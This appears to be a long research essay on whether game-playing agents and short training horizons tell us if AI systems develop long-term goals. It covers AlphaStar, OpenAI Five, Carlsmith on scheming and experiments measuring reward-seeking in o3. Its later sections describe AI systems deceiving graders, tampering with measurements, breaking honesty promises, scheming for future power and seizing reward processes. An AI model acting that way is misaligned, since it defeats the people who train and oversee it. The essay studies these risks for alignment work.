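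In tests against a fixed set of opponents, agents trained with V-trace alone won 49% of their games on average. Adding TD(λ) raised this to 73%, and adding UPGO raised it to 82%. Letting the value function also see the opponent's side of the game during training made an even bigger difference. Without this information, which the policy never had, the win rate was 22%. Much of AlphaStar's progress therefore depended on accurate estimates of who was ahead, and the improvements in those estimates did not come from human games.

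### The league

A StarCraft agent that trains only against itself may keep rediscovering strategies it has already learned to beat, because strategy A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. DeepMind addressed this by training agents against a league, a growing collection of frozen copies of its agents. The league held almost 900 players by the end.

For each race, there was one main agent, which DeepMind wanted to make as strong as possible. It played 35% of its games against current agents and 50% against past players in the league, with a preference for the ones it found hardest. If x is the agent's chance of beating an opponent, that opponent's weight in the draw is

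(1 − x)ᵖ

where p sets how strong the preference is. With p = 1, an opponent that the agent beats 40% of the time comes up six times as often as one it beats 90% of the time. The remaining 15% of games were mostly against players that the agent had forgotten how to beat and agents that had exploited it in the past.

DeepMind trained these exploiters to find weaknesses. Main exploiters played against the main agents, and league exploiters looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat. In Fortune's *artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game starcraft 2* (2019), David Silver, one of the project's leaders, compared them to the sparring partners boxers choose to sharpen one part of their technique. In the small-scale tests, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' Elo from 1,540 to 1,693, and league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

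Human strategy also entered through the league. DeepMind reset each main exploiter to the imitation policy once it had joined the league, and reset league exploiters the same way a quarter of the time. The main agents therefore kept learning to survive attacks that had developed from human play.

### What reinforcement learning added

The final agents reached ratings of 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg. This put AlphaStar above 99.8% of ranked players, at Grandmaster level for all three races. Reinforcement learning had added an average of about 2,350 points to the imitation agents' ratings. In these games the agents chose their own strategies without being given a human one to follow, although their training had taught them what human strategies look like.

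Better execution could explain some of that gain. Speed alone is an unlikely explanation because DeepMind limited how often AlphaStar could act. Its agents averaged between 200 and 260 actions a minute, depending on the race, and their human opponents between 230 and 320. In a separate test, agents trained with a higher limit did worse. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that these agents may have put more effort into refining small-scale fighting and less into learning varied strategies.

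Many StarCraft players who watched the games thought AlphaStar executed well but adapted its strategy poorly. It had a few solid openings for each race, controlled its units superbly and almost never failed to keep producing them. It was much weaker at finding out what the opponent was building and changing its plans in response. Its Zerg agents relied heavily on early attacks that a prepared opponent could stop.

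Some of AlphaStar's mistakes look like imitation without understanding. Terran players often close the entrance to their base with supply depots, which they can raise to form a wall and lower to let their own units through. In one game, AlphaStar put depots at the entrance but left a gap, and raised them after the enemy had run inside. In another, it trapped its new units behind its own buildings. Terran buildings can lift off and move, but AlphaStar destroyed one and immediately started to rebuild it in the same place.

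In late 2019, AlphaStar won four of five exhibition games against Serral, the 2018 world champion. In the game it lost, it kept making units suited to stopping an early attack after Serral had switched to a stronger late-game army. AlphaStar's reward horizon covered the whole match, but that was not enough to prevent this failure of long-range strategy.

Such failures may come from copied strategy, but they may also come from a lack of suitable opponents in the league. If the Zerg agents nearly always attacked early, the other agents had little reason to learn how to fight a late-game Zerg army. AlphaStar also moved away from the human play it started with. The mix of units that its agents built changed throughout the league, and they trained more workers than human players usually do, apparently as insurance against raids. Professional players discussed the extra workers in 2019, but nearly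 two years later they still hadn't adopted the idea.

The ladder games are not a good test of how well opponents could adapt to AlphaStar, because most of them didn't know they were playing it. According to Scientific American, some players became suspicious after noticing that three accounts had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation doesn't directly measure how easily someone could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

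### The designers' part in OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five's policy did not learn from human games, so the sceptic has to look at what the designers built, mainly the shaped reward. OpenAI's team wrote this reward at the start of the project from its own knowledge of Dota 2 and made only small adjustments afterwards.

OpenAI multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play, to stop the agent from concentrating on the late game, when heroes are powerful and rewards are plentiful. The table shows some of the main rewards that Berner and colleagues list and what they are worth at different points in a match.

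| Event | Listed reward | After 10 minutes | After 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning the match | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| Destroying an outer tower | 2.25 | 1.35 | 0.49 |
| Destroying a second-tier tower | 3 | 1.8 | 0.65 |
| Destroying a third-tier tower | 4.5 | 2.7 | 0.97 |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Death of the agent's own hero | −1 | −0.6 | −0.22 |

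Barracks are buildings inside the base, and destroying them strengthens the attacker's computer-controlled troops. The listed reward for destroying them is higher than the reward for winning, but in practice teams destroy them late enough that the reward is worth less than a win.

Discounting makes the intermediate rewards matter even more. With these rewards and the June 2018 discounting, a tower that falls after ten minutes counts about 30 times as much at the first step of the match as a win after 45 minutes. With the final 14-minute horizon, it still counts more than three times as much. For most of the opening, the agent was learning to collect towers and gold, which the designers had judged would lead to victory.

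The table also affects how to interpret the agent's habit of passing up gold to take towers. Every hero on the team receives the tower reward, while gold counts only for the hero who collects it, so an outer tower is worth as much total reward as 1,875 gold. A team that gives up some gold for a tower may be planning far ahead, or it may just be responding to the relative rewards OpenAI set for towers and gold.

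The team discovered by accident that this reward did not exactly track winning. While looking into a failed modification, a team member found that after 128 of the network's learned parameters were set to zero, the agent won about 55% of games against the unchanged version, but its shaped reward stayed about the same. Berner and colleagues think the lack of change in reward is why training had never produced the improvement.

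OpenAI also left several decisions to fixed rules. Heroes bought their items and improved their abilities in a set order, and scripts controlled the courier and chose which items to keep ready for use. Item choice is part of long-range strategy in Dota 2, because an expensive item can take many minutes to save for and then changes how the hero fights. OpenAI thought the agent would eventually have done better without the scripts, but kept them because the agent was already beating the best human players.

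Hero selection was also handled separately, as the agent trained with randomly chosen heroes and never learned to draft a team. OpenAI instead used the network's own predictor of the match result to calculate the chance of winning for all 4,900,896 possible pairings of two teams from the 17 available heroes. A program then worked backwards through the draft using minimax, which picks the option with the best outcome assuming the opponent also chooses as well as possible. In the first game against OG, OpenAI Five's predicted chance of winning was 52.8% before the humans' first pick and 65.1% after it. People wrote the search, but it relied on predictions the network had learned to make in training.

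The designers contributed a lot, but they didn't supply a strategy. The reward table has no entry for trading one lane for another, and it doesn't favour such trades, since the penalty for losing a tower equals the reward for taking one. The agent had to learn for itself when the trade was worth making. The table did assign rewards to the intermediate results, and these were probably essential given the short horizon.

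### Training on wins alone

In a small experiment, Berner and colleagues tested the importance of shaped rewards by removing them and rewarding the agent only for the result of the match. The agent reached a TrueSkill rating of 155, compared with about 105 for a scripted bot written by OpenAI that could beat beginners but not experienced amateurs. The researchers were surprised by how well the agent did, although it needed far more data than with the shaped reward.

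This is strong evidence against the claim that the designers' rewards supplied all of the strategy. But 155 is far below the 254 of the version that beat OG. The agent also played less effectively at the start of the match, though it had learned to coordinate fights nearer the end. This pattern would be expected if the agent had not yet fully learned how its opening actions affected the result.

OpenAI had described a similar experiment in 2018 with an agent for one-on-one Dota 2. The agent reached semi-professional level when trained only on winning and losing, but it learned about ten times more slowly than with shaped rewards.

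The five-against-five experiment changed the horizon as well as the reward. OpenAI set the horizon to one hour, compared with 180 seconds for the agent with shaped rewards, so a win 45 minutes away kept nearly half its weight. The experiment shows that an agent can learn a long game without intermediate rewards if the horizon is also long. Berner and colleagues report no run with a reward only for winning and a horizon of a few minutes, the combination that would test the sceptic's claim most directly.

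### Later agents with less human help

The best evidence that long strategy games don't require human examples comes from Generals.io, a simpler game. Two players expand their territory on a grid, build armies and try to capture each other's base, while most of the map is hidden. Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, trained an agent that relied on people in much the same way as AlphaStar and OpenAI Five did. It first imitated 16,320 games involving highly rated players, then trained through self-play with extra reward for holding more land, troops and castles than its opponent. Without the extra reward, the agent became too aggressive and good defenders could beat it. The version with the extra reward won 71.9% of its games against the version without it.

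A year later, *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) dropped both the human examples and the shaped rewards. Its agent started as a random network and was rewarded only for winning. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent ranked first in all ten weekly standings during a two-month trial on the public ladder. It beat the two highest-rated human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

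The game does call for some long-range investment. Capturing a castle takes 40 to 50 troops, and the castle produces one every two turns, so it needs 80 to 100 turns to replace them. The agent's training games lasted about 730 turns on average. Shaped rewards still helped at first. In a smaller experiment, they gave a lead of 150 Elo points after 24 hours, but only 90 after 48 hours. The researchers expect the lead to shrink further with more training. In this game, at least, the designers' rewards seem mainly to have saved computation.

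Straka and colleagues still had to help the agent find its first wins. A random player almost never captures a base that is 17 or more steps away, so they placed the two bases only 2 to 6 steps apart in early training games and moved them further apart as the agent improved. This helped the agent discover what winning is without showing it how to win a full-length game. The result is evidence against the need for human strategy, but it doesn't show what a short horizon can do, because the agent, like AlphaStar, did not discount future reward. Generals.io is also far simpler than StarCraft II.

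Recent work on StarCraft II is less conclusive. *Two-Bridge* (2026) tested agents that learned from scratch on a smaller StarCraft II task, without demonstrations or easier starting conditions. Most did badly, and learning was clearest when their destination was nearby. But each agent trained on consumer hardware for only 10 million steps, a thousandth of what DeepMind used in its test without human data.

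Huang and Xiao (2026) replaced the replays with language models. In *Compiled Agency*, they asked AI coding agents to write programs that play StarCraft II. The agents received a description of the game, access to it and an empty file, but no replays or example programs. They tested and rewrote their programs until they decided to stop, and the finished programs then played without further help from the model. Three programs by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each played 16 games against the strongest built-in opponent, which has unfair advantages, and won 16, 5 and 12 of them. Programs by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 won no games against it.

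In *JEV-Star* (2026), a language model makes plans and a faster controller carries them out. With GPT-6 as the planner, the system won all four of its completed matches against built-in opponents that don't cheat. It built up its economy first and attacked after seven or eight minutes. The controller on its own reached the 20-minute limit without winning. Four matches are too few for a reliable win rate, but the contrast suggests that the controller depended on the planner for longer-range strategy.

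These systems show that a StarCraft II program can be strong without recorded games to copy, but it may still depend on human knowledge, because language models learn from large amounts of human writing, which probably includes advice on how to play StarCraft. These systems have also been playing built-in opponents, and AlphaStar's imitation policy already beat the built-in Elite AI in 96% of games before reinforcement learning began.

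## The view that short training keeps AI systems to short-term aims

The long-range strategies of OpenAI Five and AlphaStar served to win the match in progress. Some researchers expect future AI systems to have similarly limited aims. They argue that if training rewards only what a system achieves within a week, the system will probably learn to pursue what it can get in that time. It might plan well over longer periods when a task requires it, but it would have no reason of its own to want power years from now.

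Rohin Shah defends this view with an argument about which goals training produces. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman mainly argue instead that long-range planning would give an AI little advantage over people.

### Shah on the goals that training produces

Shah heads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). In an interview published in June 2026 by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and runs a podcast, he gave his own opinion on a common worry about deception. The people and programs that score an AI's work during training make mistakes, so a system that deceives them may score better than an honest one. Training might then teach deception by accident, and a deceptive system might go on to take control from people. Shah agrees that the accident could happen fairly easily and may even be likely. He doubts that it would lead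 to a takeover, for these reasons:

1. Developers will not run reinforcement learning on tasks that take a year. The tasks may last "a week or a month at most".
2. What a system learns from such tasks, by default, is to cheat and seek reward in ways that give it a high score by the end of that time.
3. Taking over the world is useful only for an ambitious goal, and such a goal would have to reach much further ahead.

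The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, gives the limit as one week in his summary of the episode, but Shah's spoken estimate went up to a month.

The third step relies on instrumental convergence. Money, influence and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals might all seek them. But these resources take time to acquire and use. A system whose goal is a high score by Friday gains nothing from influence it would have only next year.

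Shah's claim is about the default outcome. He knows of no argument that rules out deception spreading from short tasks to long ones, and he finds this plausible enough to work on preventing it. He also takes little comfort from the good behaviour of current models, because people can still follow what those models are doing. His case therefore depends heavily on how long training tasks are and on how goals learned in them carry over to other situations.

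Tasks are already getting longer. In July 2026 OpenAI described models that may act for days or even weeks without a person directing them, though the tasks used to train them may be shorter than those they do in use. If training tasks grow to several months, Shah's first step will need revising, but the limit would still be far short of a decade.

### Barak and Edelman on the value of long-range planning

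In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman (2022) accept for the sake of argument that AI will far surpass people in many fields and that some systems will plan over years. They ask whether such systems would beat people assisted by AI that has no long-term goals. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, the other run entirely by AI.

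Proponents of this view use "long-term goal" to mean one on the scale of taking over the world, which requires planning over long periods and around large numbers of other agents. Winning a chess game is a short-term goal in their sense, and so is designing a bridge, because engineers can test a design before anyone builds it. A ten-year company strategy is long-term because nobody can judge it with confidence until the company has carried it out.

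They think that a loss of human control requires two things to be true. There must be a powerful AI with long-term goals, and in several key domains only AIs with long-term goals must be powerful. Their argument is mostly against the second. It has three main parts:

1. The further ahead anyone tries to predict, the less extra skill helps, because small uncertainties grow until a simple rule of thumb does as well as an elaborate model.
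2. People may be able to get most of the benefit of a long-term system without its goals, by extracting useful parts from it or having it explain its plans in a form that they can check.
3. Training on distant rewards is hard, so developers will build powerful systems with short-term objectives, and long-term goals will not reliably emerge from these.

For the first part of their argument, Barak and Edelman point to weather forecasting, where computation-heavy models are most useful over days to weeks. They also cite scores from Swedish army entrance exams. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees about 0.85, and mayors about 0.6. If fast information processing were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, around three standard deviations above the average.

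The third part includes an argument about probability. Suppose that a reward comes only after H steps, and that each step has a probability p of leading to a dead end. The chance of reaching the reward is then

(1 − p)ᴴ

If p, the chance of failing at each step, is one in a thousand, about 37% of attempts survive 1,000 steps, but only about one in 490 million survive 20,000 steps, the length of a Dota match. OpenAI Five still learned at that length, helped by its shaped rewards. It could also recover from most mistakes, and in self-play one side wins every completed match, however badly both play. Barak and Edelman attribute AlphaZero's success at chess to similar advantages. A chess program has few legal moves to choose from and can return to a position to try something else, whereas a company can't replay a year to find out which decision ruined it.

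Barak and Edelman argue that short-term training would not reliably produce long-term goals. They describe an AI programmer that receives a reward whenever its code passes a set of tests. Once in use, the system also writes the tests for its own future work. It could write one faulty test, accept a low reward on that task and collect easy rewards on all the later ones. Barak and Edelman think it would have no tendency to do this, because training maximised the reward for each task separately. They argue that a long-term goal would emerge consistently only if it caused success on the short-term objective or at least correlated with it.

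They overstate the conclusion at one point, writing that short-term systems "cannot by design have any long-term goals". In a footnote to that sentence, they concede that training in short episodes might produce such goals by accident, but they expect preventing this to be easier than aligning a system built to care about the distant future.

In 2022, the essay could describe reinforcement learning as having had very limited success outside games and other simple settings, but leading developers have since made reinforcement learning a large part of how they train language models. The essay's point about chaos doesn't depend on the training method, so this change doesn't affect that point.

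Shah's case doesn't rely on Barak and Edelman's, but it is weaker if they are wrong about the value of long-range planning. A company that could gain a large advantage from an AI with a ten-year strategy would have a strong motive to find a way to train one. If Barak and Edelman are right, companies have less reason to build such a system, and a system that acquired a long-term goal by accident would gain less from pursuing it.

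### Replies about advantage

Several readers objected to the evidence about chief executives. If intelligence helps a leader at every level but charisma, connections and luck also matter, then selecting for all of them will produce leaders who are not the most intelligent people available, even though more intelligence would have improved each of them. Barak and Edelman anticipated a similar objection and replied that companies pay chief executives so much that they would presumably hire smarter ones if it helped. That is a reasonable answer within the human range of intelligence, but the Swedish data can't show what happens far above it.

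Another reader questioned the comparison with the weather. Weather stays within a fairly fixed range, so the best long-run forecast is the average, but technology and wealth have grown for centuries without settling around any average. Barak answered that simple rules capture the predictable part of such trends and that the rest is noise, which complex models handle worse. This seems right about forecasting, but an actor can keep acquiring resources without forecasting much, and would benefit from being faster at each step. Acquiring more computers whenever they are cheap, for example, is a long-term strategy that doesn't require working out an elaborate tree of moves and countermoves.

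A related objection is that superhuman skill at short tasks may be dangerous by itself. If elaborate plans are useless, a capable system won't rely on them. One commenter imagined such a system breaking into computer networks and copying its code onto as many machines as possible, which requires excellent engineering but hardly any foresight. Barak replied that hacking is a well-specified task with results people can check, so it doesn't need an AI with long-term goals. The essay also suggests that defenders could use short-term AI to make far more software provably secure.

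This answer shows that long-term systems would not be the only ones able to hack. Whether that keeps people safe depends on whether defenders have access to systems as good as the attacker's and have repaired the important software in time. An attacker also needs only one weakness. A commenter on Barak's blog made the same point about strategy in general, saying that to rule out a takeover, one would have to argue that no long-range plan would give an AI a decisive advantage, while the essay gives reasons only why most would not.

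### Where an episode ends

Shah's argument requires a correct measure of how far ahead training reaches, and task length may be the wrong one. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes the intuitive episode, a natural unit such as one game or conversation, from the incentivized episode, the period after an action during which its consequences can still affect training updates. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode can't exceed six months. It may be much shorter, but it can also be longer than what developers call an episode.

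Revising rewards later can lengthen an AI's reward horizon even when its training tasks are short. A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay described a business that trains an AI to write code. The AI learns about code, servers and users from quick feedback, and the business gets the best results by running the AI's code and measuring what happens. Suppose the AI learns to tamper with the measurements. An obvious response is to check the work again after six months, lower the scores of code that only looked good, and train on the new scores. The reward horizon for a one-week task is then six months, and a system that seeks reward would then gain from tampering only if the tampering stayed hidden for that long.

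The length of the task is therefore only a lower bound on how far ahead training can reach, and better supervision may extend the actual horizon. The horizon is still finite, because no revision made after training ends can affect the system. Shah would need to include any delay before the final scoring in his week or month.

The learning algorithm can also link episodes that look separate. Carlsmith describes a test by Krueger and colleagues (2020) in which an agent chooses each day between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent. An agent that always gives earns 10 points a day from the second day onwards, while one that always takes earns 1. But on any single day, taking earns one point more than giving. Agents trained with simple policy-gradient methods, the family that includes OpenAI Five's algorithm, learned to take the point. Some agents trained with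 Q-learning, which estimates the reward that follows each action, learned to give almost 90% of the time.

The Q-learning agent's giving was surprising because its training ignored the rewards of later days. The likely cause is that an agent that usually gives will usually start the day with 10 points from giving the day before. Its average reward on days when it gives is therefore high, even though that day's giving didn't produce those points. Krueger and colleagues chose starting values that encouraged this effect, so it may be rare in practice. But it shows that developers can't infer an agent's true horizon just from the one they intended.

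Selection between agents could also favor aims that extend beyond a single game. In an example Carlsmith calls unrealistic, a developer trains 1,000 StarCraft agents for 100 games each and keeps whichever does best in the last game. An agent that sacrificed early games to play the last one better would have an advantage, even though training within each game never rewards this. Carlsmith thinks such selection may be much weaker than ordinary training updates.

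### How a goal could reach beyond training

Even if developers measure the horizon correctly, a system might learn a goal that extends past it. In Carlsmith's example, an agent is rewarded for collecting gold coins within ten minutes. It could learn the goal "get coins in these ten minutes" or "get coins over all time". If the agent has no chance to give up coins now for more coins later, both goals lead to the same behaviour and reward. Similarly, some people care about effects a trillion years away, although evolution has run for only a few billion years and so never selected people for such effects.

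A system trained on short tasks might still develop a longer-term goal. As Carlsmith notes, goals don't naturally come with a time limit. A system that has learned to solve mathematical problems within five minutes might still favour outcomes in which a problem gets solved later. It is also unclear what unit of time a system would use. It might learn to finish within a certain number of steps or clicks, which could take a very different amount of time outside training. For example, the steps of a single Dota match would take more than two years at one step an hour.

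The main argument against expecting a longer-term goal to develop is that training exerts no direct pressure towards it and will often work against it. If the mathematical system spends its five minutes writing a letter urging future generations to solve the problem, it gets no reward, and training makes that behaviour less likely. Developers can also create such conflicts deliberately, for example by offering the coin collector fewer coins now in exchange for more after the episode, then training it to refuse.

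This correction could stop working once the system understands its own training. A system with a long-term goal might then refuse the offer so that training leaves the goal unchanged. Carlsmith calls a system a schemer if it seeks reward during training to gain power for itself or other AIs later. A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay used this possibility in a counting argument. In this argument, very few short-term goals lead to the best possible score, but a huge range of long-term goals could, because each gives a capable system a reason to perform well until training ends, so training might arrive at one of them.

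Another participant in that discussion called this speculative but plausible, and doubted that anyone could predict which goals training favours without much closer evidence. Knowing the number of possible goals is certainly not enough, because training changes a system through small adjustments, each of which tends to improve its score. Carlsmith compares this to trying to turn a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family into someone devoted to the distant future by slightly changing the strength of connections in his brain. Making the man look slightly further ahead would not make him a schemer, so that step might not be rewarded. Carlsmith adds that intuitions about what small steps can achieve are unreliable, since many people once thought that eyes could not evolve.

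Carlsmith also suspects that longer training tasks make long-term goals more likely, because a system trained on month-long tasks would be more used to thinking about distant consequences. But no training on Earth can directly reward concern for galaxies trillions of years from now, so the same basic objection to expecting such goals applies to both month-long and five-minute tasks.

Developers may also try to create long-term goals on purpose. Waiting a year to see how each decision affects a company's profits would make training too slow, so managers could immediately reward an AI for decisions they expect to be profitable. If this works, the system has a goal that extends far beyond the training episode. It might instead learn to impress the managers, or acquire some other long-term goal that they can't distinguish from the one they wanted. A week-long training task would then provide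 little reassurance about the system's aims.

### What the game-playing agents can contribute

The game-playing agents are evidence about long-range competence. OpenAI Five's success despite heavy discounting weakens Barak and Edelman's argument about distant rewards, at least where developers have a fast simulator and can reward intermediate results. It has little bearing on their claim about chaos, because a Dota match has ten players and fixed rules, and winning one is a short-term goal by their definition.

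The agents provide almost no evidence about whether short training keeps a system's aims short. Nobody tested whether any of them wanted something beyond its current match, and their ordinary games could not have revealed it. No match affects the next, so an agent that cared only about the current match would choose the same moves as one that wanted to win as many matches as possible over all time. To distinguish them, researchers would have to let the agent give up one match for an advantage in later ones, much as Krueger and colleagues let agents give up points on one day to gain more on later days.

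A game agent willing to make that sacrifice would still be quite unlike the systems Shah discusses. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-hacking, getting a high reward through actions the designers did not intend, from reward-seeking, reasoning about what will bring a high reward and acting on it. His example of reward-hacking is a boat-racing agent that learned to spin in circles because this scored points. The agent had no concept of a reward process, so it could not have been trying to satisfy one. The same is very probably true of OpenAI Five, whose observations covered only the game. Large language models, by contrast, are trained on text about how developers train AI, so they can form beliefs about what gets rewarded.

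### What training has led language models to pursue

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether such beliefs affect behaviour. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The grader, the automated process that scores a model, usually rewards what users want, so in ordinary tasks a model that tries to satisfy the grader is hard to tell from one that does what users want. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs about what the grader rewards and what users want.

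They did this by training the models further on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides and transcripts of meetings. One copy of a model learned that the grader prefers a certain feature in computer code and that users prefer the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. The features had no right answer, for example whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. If R is how often a copy uses the feature, the measure of reward-seeking is

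Δ = logit R(grader prefers it) − logit R(grader prefers the opposite)

where logit R = ln(R/(1 − R)), the logarithm of the odds. A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. Giving the other party the opposite preference is important, because in early trials models that learned what one party liked often inferred that the others liked it too. The researchers also checked the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership, and on a set of short programming tasks it identified the right one each time.

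Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the o3 versions sided with the grader more often as reinforcement learning went on. Their choices in comparisons that did not involve the grader changed little. In another test, a model had promised to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The late version broke it 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% after learning that the grader rewards honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Believing that the grader rewards finishing the task, rather than honesty, multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by nearly 70 for the late version and by about two for the earlier one.

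These results support Shah's second step, that training tends to produce systems that seek reward, but they don't establish how far ahead such systems look. Højmark and colleagues explain that a model might seek reward for its own sake, or to protect some other goal and gain influence later. Their test gives the same result in both cases, although Shah expects the first and people who fear schemers are worried about the second. To distinguish these motives, a test would also have to vary when the benefit arrives, or whether the grader still has any power over the model.

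It is also unclear how general the effect is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo and o3 differ in many ways, so this doesn't refute the original result, but it counts against assuming that any reinforcement learning will produce reward-seekers.

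One proposed explanation for such differences is the variety of the training tasks. Working out what the grader rewards can help with every kind of task, while a habit that helps with one kind is useless elsewhere. *Physics of RL* presents a simple mathematical model in which reward-seeking can become dominant, even if it is very rare at first, if training is diverse enough. If this holds for real systems, broader training could change a model's aims even if no single task gets longer.

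Researchers have begun to measure these pressures directly. Teun van der Weij and colleagues from several organisations, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), introduce a formal framework for calculating which training pressures make a trait more or less common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe natural selection. In its simplest form it is

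change in the average trait = Cov(w, z)/w̄

where z is how strongly a response shows the trait, w is how strongly training reinforces that response, and w̄ is the average of w. Suppose that half of a model's responses show some trait, and that training multiplies the frequency of those responses by 1.1 and of the others by 0.9. The trait's share rises from 50% to 55%, even if the reward has nothing to do with the trait itself.

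The paper demonstrates this in a small artificial system. The reward depended only on the quality of each action, but traits that tended to accompany high quality became more common, and those that tended to accompany poor quality became rarer. A trait that no action displayed could not spread. This result fits Barak and Edelman's condition that a long-term goal must be correlated with the short-term objective, but it also shows that a correlation can be enough. It is still unclear whether long-term goals appear in real models often enough, and accompany high reward closely enough, to become more common in the same way.

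Short-term aims might also be dangerous, which would undermine Shah's third step. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that reward on the current episode is only one of several motives centred on doing well in training, and that some of the others are at least as plausible and carry different risks. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), also from Redwood, describes how such motives could lead to people losing control, though it calls the analysis speculative. Carlsmith gives the example of a system that cares only about its reward over the next month. It would still have a reason to help seize control of the reward process if doing so could increase its reward within that month. The safety a short horizon provides therefore depends partly on how quickly a system could take that control, and more capable systems would presumably need less time.

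## When discounting shortens strategy and when it does not

Arithmetic can settle part of the disagreement about short horizons without experiments, because the discount factor and the rewards determine which strategies training favours, at least if training works perfectly. A short horizon makes some long strategies worthless and barely affects others. It can also make learning easier.

### What an investment has to return

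Suppose an agent gives up a reward of c now to get a reward of R after a delay d. If the reward half-life is h, the later reward keeps 2^(−d/h) of its weight, so the trade increases the discounted sum only if

R × 2^(−d/h) > c

With a half-life of five minutes and a delay of 20 minutes, four half-lives pass, so an investment's return R must be more than 16 times its cost c. With the 46-second half-life that OpenAI used when it began training its June 2018 agent, R must be more than about 70 million times c. The table shows the multiple of its cost that an investment must return to be worthwhile.

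| Half-life | Payoff after 3 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 seconds | 15 | about 8,000 | about 70 million |
| 5 minutes | 1.5 | 4 | 16 |
| 9.7 minutes (final OpenAI Five) | 1.2 | 2 | 4.2 |

Solving the same inequality for the delay gives the longest worthwhile wait:

d = h × log₂(R/c)

A reward's half-life is the time it takes discounting to halve its value. An investment that doubles its stake is worth making only if the return arrives within one half-life, and one that returns a thousand times its stake only if the return arrives within about ten. Increasing the return 500-fold therefore extends the longest worthwhile wait only about tenfold, while lengthening the half-life extends it proportionally.

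Many long strategies bring some reward along the way. If a rewarded milestone comes every three minutes and the half-life is five minutes, each stage has to return only about 1.5 times what the agent put into it. These factors multiply, so an agent that reinvested everything at each stage for 20 minutes would still need a total gain of 16 times. Milestones help when the agent keeps some of the reward, because the final reward then has less to make up for. For example, suppose an agent gives up 1 unit of reward at the start and earns 0.5 units each at three, six and nine minutes. Those rewards are worth 0.69 at the start, so a final reward after 20 minutes has to be only about 5, instead of 16. With a half-life of 46 seconds, the same milestones are worth less than 0.04 and hardly help.

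Losses and gains can also be spread over time. Suppose a team loses c gold a minute for the first ten minutes of a 45-minute match and gains g gold a minute for the remaining 35. Without discounting, the plan has a positive return if g is more than 0.29c. With a half-life of five minutes, g has to be more than 3c. If g equals c, the team gains more than three times as much gold as it loses, but the plan's discounted return is negative, so training would still discourage it.

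### When only the win is rewarded

The investment rule compares an early reward with a later one. If the only reward is for the match result, there is no early reward to give up, so discounting has a different effect.

Let a win be worth +1 and a loss −1, and let p be the chance of winning. If the match ends at time t, the discounted value is

(2p − 1) × 2^(−t/h)

If two moves lead to matches of the same length, the second factor is the same for both, so the move with the better chance of winning has the higher value. This is true for any half-life, even one of a few seconds, so a short horizon alone doesn't make an agent ignore the end of the match.

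Discounting can change the ranking of moves when they lead to matches of different lengths. Suppose one plan wins 55% of the time and ends the match in 10 minutes, while another wins 60% of the time but takes 20 minutes. With a half-life of five minutes, the quick plan is worth 0.10 × 1/4 = 0.025 and the slow one 0.20 × 1/16 = 0.0125, so training favours the plan that wins less often. The two are equal at a half-life of 10 minutes, and the slow plan is better at any longer one. At the final OpenAI Five's half-life of 9.7 minutes, they are almost equal.

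For a team that is behind, 2p − 1 is negative, so discounting favours delay. With the five-minute half-life, a 40% chance of winning in ten minutes is worth −0.05, while a 35% chance in 20 minutes is worth about −0.019. Training would favour prolonging the match even though this makes a win less likely. OpenAI Five finished games quickly when it was ahead, and its later versions avoided fights when they were behind. Both habits fit the formula, but they are also sensible Dota strategy, so discounting may not be the cause.

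The result also depends on how the designer scores a loss. If a loss is worth 0 instead of −1, the values become p × 2^(−t/h), and the 60% plan is better only if the half-life is longer than about 80 minutes. Without discounting, both scoring methods would lead to the same choice.

Even when discounting preserves the ranking of options, the differences between them may be too small to learn from. Raising the chance of winning by ten percentage points is worth 0.1 if the match ends in five minutes, but only about 0.0004 if it ends in 45. An ideal learner would still choose correctly, but a real one has to detect that difference among much larger random variations in its estimates.

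Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the case of a single reward for success and used it to train language models. If p is the chance of success and L is the average number of steps in a successful attempt, then for γ close to 1 the discounted value is approximately

p × (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1))

The chance of success matters most here, and speed decides only between policies that succeed equally often. If γ is lower, a quick policy that succeeds less often can have a higher discounted return than a slower, more reliable one.

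In experiments by Ayoub and colleagues, a step was one token of reasoning (a word or part of a word), and the reward came only for a correct answer to a mathematics problem. On a set of school problems, discounting shortened the average response of the model Qwen2.5 7B from 218 tokens to 170, while accuracy stayed at 91%. The researchers chose values of the discount factor γ that did not reduce accuracy in training, so the result shows only that some discounts are harmless. When they lowered γ further with a smaller model, the answers became even shorter, but accuracy could fall.

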